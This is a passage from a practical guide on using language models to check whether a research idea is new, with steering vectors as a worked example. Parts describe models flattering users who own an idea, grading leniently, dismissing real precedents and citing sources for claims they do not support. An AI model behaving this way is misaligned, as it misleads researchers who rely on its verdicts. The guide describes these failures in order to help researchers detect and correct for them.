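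Resistance can also depend on how a request is worded. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about personal choices, such as a name for a cat. Many newer models agreed less often when the user added "right?" to the preferred option than when the user asked a neutral question. But when the user said they had settled on an option and then asked whether it was better, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often under the first wording and 48 points more often under the second. These results may not carry over to novelty, which has a factual answer, unlike the choice of a cat's name. Still, a student who asks "This is new, right?" could get a guarded reply, while one who writes "I've settled on this for my thesis. Is it new?" could get encouragement.

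## Checking a single idea, step by step

A researcher who has only an afternoon to check one idea can't run a crossed test on hundreds of others. They can still get a useful answer if they use the model mainly to find and compare earlier work, and ask it to judge novelty only late in the process.

1. Write the claim in one sentence without saying whose idea it is. This guards against flattery, which a mention of ownership can trigger, and against a claim that shifts during the check. If the model's answer praises a contribution that isn't in the sentence, the claim has shifted.
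2. List other names for each part of the claim. A search in the wrong words typically returns real papers that are all slightly off the topic, or all from the past year or two.
3. Ask the model for the closest earlier work before asking for any verdict. A model that has already answered "new" may describe the precedents to fit. The sign is a list of papers that plainly contain the idea, each with a small difference attached.
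4. Search papers, preprints and forums separately, because no index covers all three. If every result is a journal article and the field does much of its thinking on forums, the search has a gap.
5. Open a fresh session with memory off and have the model compare the sentence with each source, part by part. This guards against lenient grading, which tends to show as an overall "novel synthesis" with no part identified as new.
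6. Open every source the model cites. Some citations lead nowhere, and others lead to a real paper that doesn't contain what the model described.
7. Ask a specialist whether they know of earlier work. Nothing else on this list can reveal unpublished work, and the gap shows only when the specialist names something that every search missed. The reply will probably take longer than the afternoon.

### One technique under many names

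Steering vectors, a technique from AI alignment research, make a good test because several groups described them in different words. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces activations, which are long lists of numbers that later layers use. A researcher who doesn't know the literature might think of changing those numbers directly and write, "Adding a vector to a language model's internal activations, computed from the difference between two contrasting prompts, steers its output without retraining."

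The idea isn't new, and parts of it predate its name. Subramani, Bowman and Cho (2019), in *Can Unconditional Language Models Recover Arbitrary Sentences?*, added "bias terms" to the hidden state of a recurrent network, an earlier kind of language model. If the model was large enough, adding a single vector could make it reproduce almost any given sentence. In May 2022, Subramani, Suresh and Peters, in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, did the same with OpenAI's GPT-2 and called the additions "steering vectors". They also averaged the vectors for positive and negative sentences from Yelp reviews separately, then took the difference between the two averages. Adding enough of this difference turned "the desserts were very bland" into "the desserts were very tasty".

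Posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, introduced "activation addition" in 2023. The vgel.me blog post *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, which uses another name, "control vector", dates the work on GPT-2-XL to May of that year. A paper, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), followed in August. Its method takes the vector directly from the model's activations on a pair of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", whereas the 2022 paper found each vector by gradient descent. In October, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) presented a broader set of methods for reading and controlling what a model represents.

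Whether the researcher finds any of this depends heavily on their search terms. The table shows what searches returned in December 2026 and what can be found through the papers' reference lists.

| Search or route | What it finds |
|---|---|
| "adding a vector to its internal activations", on the preprint server arXiv | Only papers from 2025 and 2026 |
| "adding a vector to its hidden states", on arXiv | The 2022 paper, in second place |
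| "representation engineering" | Only papers about engineering design |
| The full title of the paper by Zou and colleagues | That paper |
| References in that paper | The 2023 forum posts and the August 2023 paper, but not the 2022 paper |
| References in the August 2023 paper | The 2022 paper |
| References in the 2022 paper | The 2019 paper |

Replacing "internal activations" with "hidden states" was enough to find the 2022 paper, probably because its abstract uses "hidden states" and never mentions activations. The researcher could have thought of that synonym in advance, along with "representations" and "latent space", but could hardly have guessed "bias terms" or "algebraic value editing", the forum authors' earlier name for activation addition.

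The recent papers in the list are useful because they cite older work. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes the whole technique in three steps and traces the difference method to the 2023 work. A reader would learn from it that the idea dates back at least to 2023, but not that it is older. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) goes further back and links work from 2020, 2022 and 2023 in a single paragraph. When a search returns only recent papers, reading the related-work sections of two or three is often quicker than trying more keywords.

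### Comparing the parts and opening the sources

In a fresh session, the model compares each part of the sentence with each source. For this example, the answer should look like this:

| Part of the claim | 2019 paper | 2022 paper | August 2023 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vector added to the hidden states steers a model whose weights stay fixed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A difference between contrasting examples changes a quality such as sentiment | No | Yes | Yes |
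| The vector comes directly from activations on two prompts | No | No | Yes |

A researcher who found only the 2022 paper would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the last part of the idea might be new.

Shared names are a poor substitute for this comparison. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats "activation engineering" and "representation engineering" as two names for one approach. But Zou and colleagues distinguish their work from activation engineering because they also read a model's representations and introduce ways of tuning them. A paper can therefore lack the part that matters despite having the right label, or contain it under a different one.

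Opening the sources takes the most time, but skipping it is risky. *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, cites a study of specialised search tools such as Lexis+AI, which is used in legal research. Those tools gave false information, or cited a real source for something it didn't support, between 17% and 33% of the time. Meiklejohn adds in *Science at LLM Speed* that even a system that fetches its sources can misunderstand a paper or cite it for a larger claim than its experiment supports.

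The researcher also needs to check dates at the source. The August 2023 paper now reports results on LLaMA-3, which Meta released in 2024, so its current text must be a later revision. Zou and colleagues also cite it under a different title. If priority depends on a particular result, the researcher has to find the first version that contains it.

A specialist may know of connections that a keyword search would miss. Subramani, first author on both the 2019 and 2022 papers, presents them as work on steering vectors in *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026), although the term dates only from the 2022 paper. Specialists can also overstate novelty. Subramani writes that the 2022 work was the first to show that a concept can be steered while a model runs, but *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* lists an earlier method, Plug-and-Play Language Models, which controls text by optimising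 activations using a separate classifier. Whether that method counts as a precedent depends on whether the claim is about adding a fixed vector or about changing activations in any way, which is a good reason to settle the claim's wording first.

This case is easier than most because the technique became popular, so dozens of later papers refer to it. If the idea had appeared only in a forum post that nobody cited, the researcher would have to find the post directly.

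### What an empty search is worth

If the search finds nothing, how confident the researcher can be that the idea is new depends on how likely the idea was to exist already and how often such a search finds prior work when it exists.

Take 100 ideas like this one, and suppose that 70 of them already exist somewhere. A search that finds existing work 80% of the time catches 56 of the 70 and misses 14. The other 30 ideas are new, so the search comes back empty 44 times, and in 14 of those cases the idea is old. That leaves a 32% chance that the idea exists. As a formula, with q for the chance that the idea exists and s for the chance that the search finds it,

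chance that it exists after no hit = q × (1 − s) / (q × (1 − s) + 1 − q)

This assumes that the search never produces a false match for a new idea.

Now suppose the model dismisses a quarter of the real matches, as flattery or lenient grading might lead it to do. It then dismisses 14 of the 56 precedents found. The model now reports "nothing matches" 58 times, and 28 of those ideas are old, so an idea that gets this report has a 48% chance of being old, even after an apparently thorough search.

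A second search helps a lot if it is independent of the first. If it succeeds 60% of the time, it catches about 8 of the 14 old ideas that the first one missed, and the chance that an idea that passes is old falls from 32% to 16%. But if the model wrongly dismisses a quarter of the matches in both searches, independently each time, that chance is 34%, slightly worse than the 32% after one search whose results the researcher reads properly. A researcher with an hour left may therefore do better to read the papers already found than to search again.

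Two searches are rarely independent, because the same things tend to make both fail. The second search helps only when it succeeds where the first one failed. Two search engines given the phrase "internal activations" could both miss a paper that uses the term "hidden states", and a model that writes the queries for both searches will probably use the same vocabulary twice. Obscure work is hard to find with any search. If the second search caught only 2 of the 14 missed ideas, the chance would fall from 32% to 29%, even if that search succeeded 60% of the time overall.

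A second search is therefore most useful when it uses a different method from the first. If the first was a keyword search of preprints, then following reference lists, searching a forum or asking a person will usually add more than another keyword search.

The 70% and the 80% are guesses, but the researcher can improve on them. They can check the 70% by counting how many of their last ten ideas turned out to exist already. If three did, the same empty search leaves only an 8% chance that the new idea exists. They can check the 80% by describing in plain words five papers they know well, running the same search and counting how many it finds. Five papers give only a very rough figure, but that is enough to reveal a search that hardly works. The search-based checks that Gupta and Pruthi tested did worse than 80%, so that guess may be too high.

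### Reading a change in the verdict

If the verdict changes during the afternoon, what the researcher had just altered is a clue to the cause.

| What happens | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| "New" becomes "not new" once the earlier paper is in the prompt | Missing knowledge |
| "New" becomes "not new" when the claim uses another name for one part | Missing knowledge, because the wording hid the match |
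| "Not new" becomes "new" when the prompt says "my idea" | Flattery |
| "Not new" becomes "new" after an objection that contains no evidence | Flattery |
| "New" survives a fresh session with the precedent in view and no owner | Lenient grading or failed recognition |
| "Not new" appears only when the prompt asks for harshness, with no precedent named | A stricter standard |
| The verdict changes when the same prompt runs again | Instability, which says nothing about the idea |

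The last row limits what the others can show, so the researcher should run each version of the prompt at least three times and ignore any change that doesn't repeat. Even a repeated change on one idea is only weak evidence of how the model generally behaves. It is more useful for choosing the next step, such as searching again under another name if a synonym changed the answer.

### How published checklists compare

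*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, from September 2025, offers the best-known checklist. It tells readers to show their project to a model they haven't discussed it with, ideally from a new account, or otherwise with memory and personalisation off. Its prompt avoids suggesting that the project is the reader's own. Readers should also decide how much weight to give the answer before they see it, which makes an unwelcome answer harder to dismiss. They should then test a specific prediction before asking other people for feedback.

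The post also warns against showing a critical answer to the chatbot that helped develop the idea, because that chatbot may argue against the criticism. The new model can also start dismissing the criticism in a long discussion, once it becomes clear what the user wants. These warnings support doing the comparison in a short, fresh session.

Its weakness is missing knowledge, since the prompt asks directly how novel the project is and no step involves searching the literature. One commenter noticed this gap and called related work one of the most productive things to ask a model about. Another recommended asking whether prior art exists instead of whether the idea is novel.

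*NOVA-Test* is a more complete protocol for checking hypotheses that language models generate. A hypothesis has to pass three gates: a check that the analogy behind it holds, an audit against the nearest earlier work, and a plan for proving it false. The audit covered 488 works and labelled 10 of 12 hypotheses "plausibly novel". The label is rightly tentative, because a match could exist outside those 488 works.

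Both checklists include making a prediction that could fail. The seven steps above leave this out because it tests whether an idea is right, not whether it is new. In both, a model's general impression isn't enough to judge novelty, but the post mostly guards against flattery and *NOVA-Test* against missing prior work.

### Reporting the result

"I checked and it's new" gives a colleague or supervisor nothing to work with. A short form fixes that. For the steering example, it might read:

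| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Adding a vector to a language model's internal activations, computed from the difference between two contrasting prompts, steers its output without retraining |
| Words searched | "internal activations", "hidden states", "representation engineering" |
| Places and date | arXiv and the reference lists of three papers, December 2026 |
| Not searched | Theses, patents, work in languages other than English |
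| Closest work found | *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, August 2023, and the forum posts before it |
| What it already contains | All three parts of the claim |
| What remains | Nothing in the claim as stated |
| Sources opened | All of those listed |
| Specialist asked | Not yet |

If the search had not found the idea in earlier work, the researcher should still name the nearest paper in the entry for the closest work and explain how it differs. The conclusion would be "no earlier work found in these places by this date", with a rough estimate of the chance that the idea exists anyway. A reader who knows the field can then quickly see which names and places the researcher never tried.
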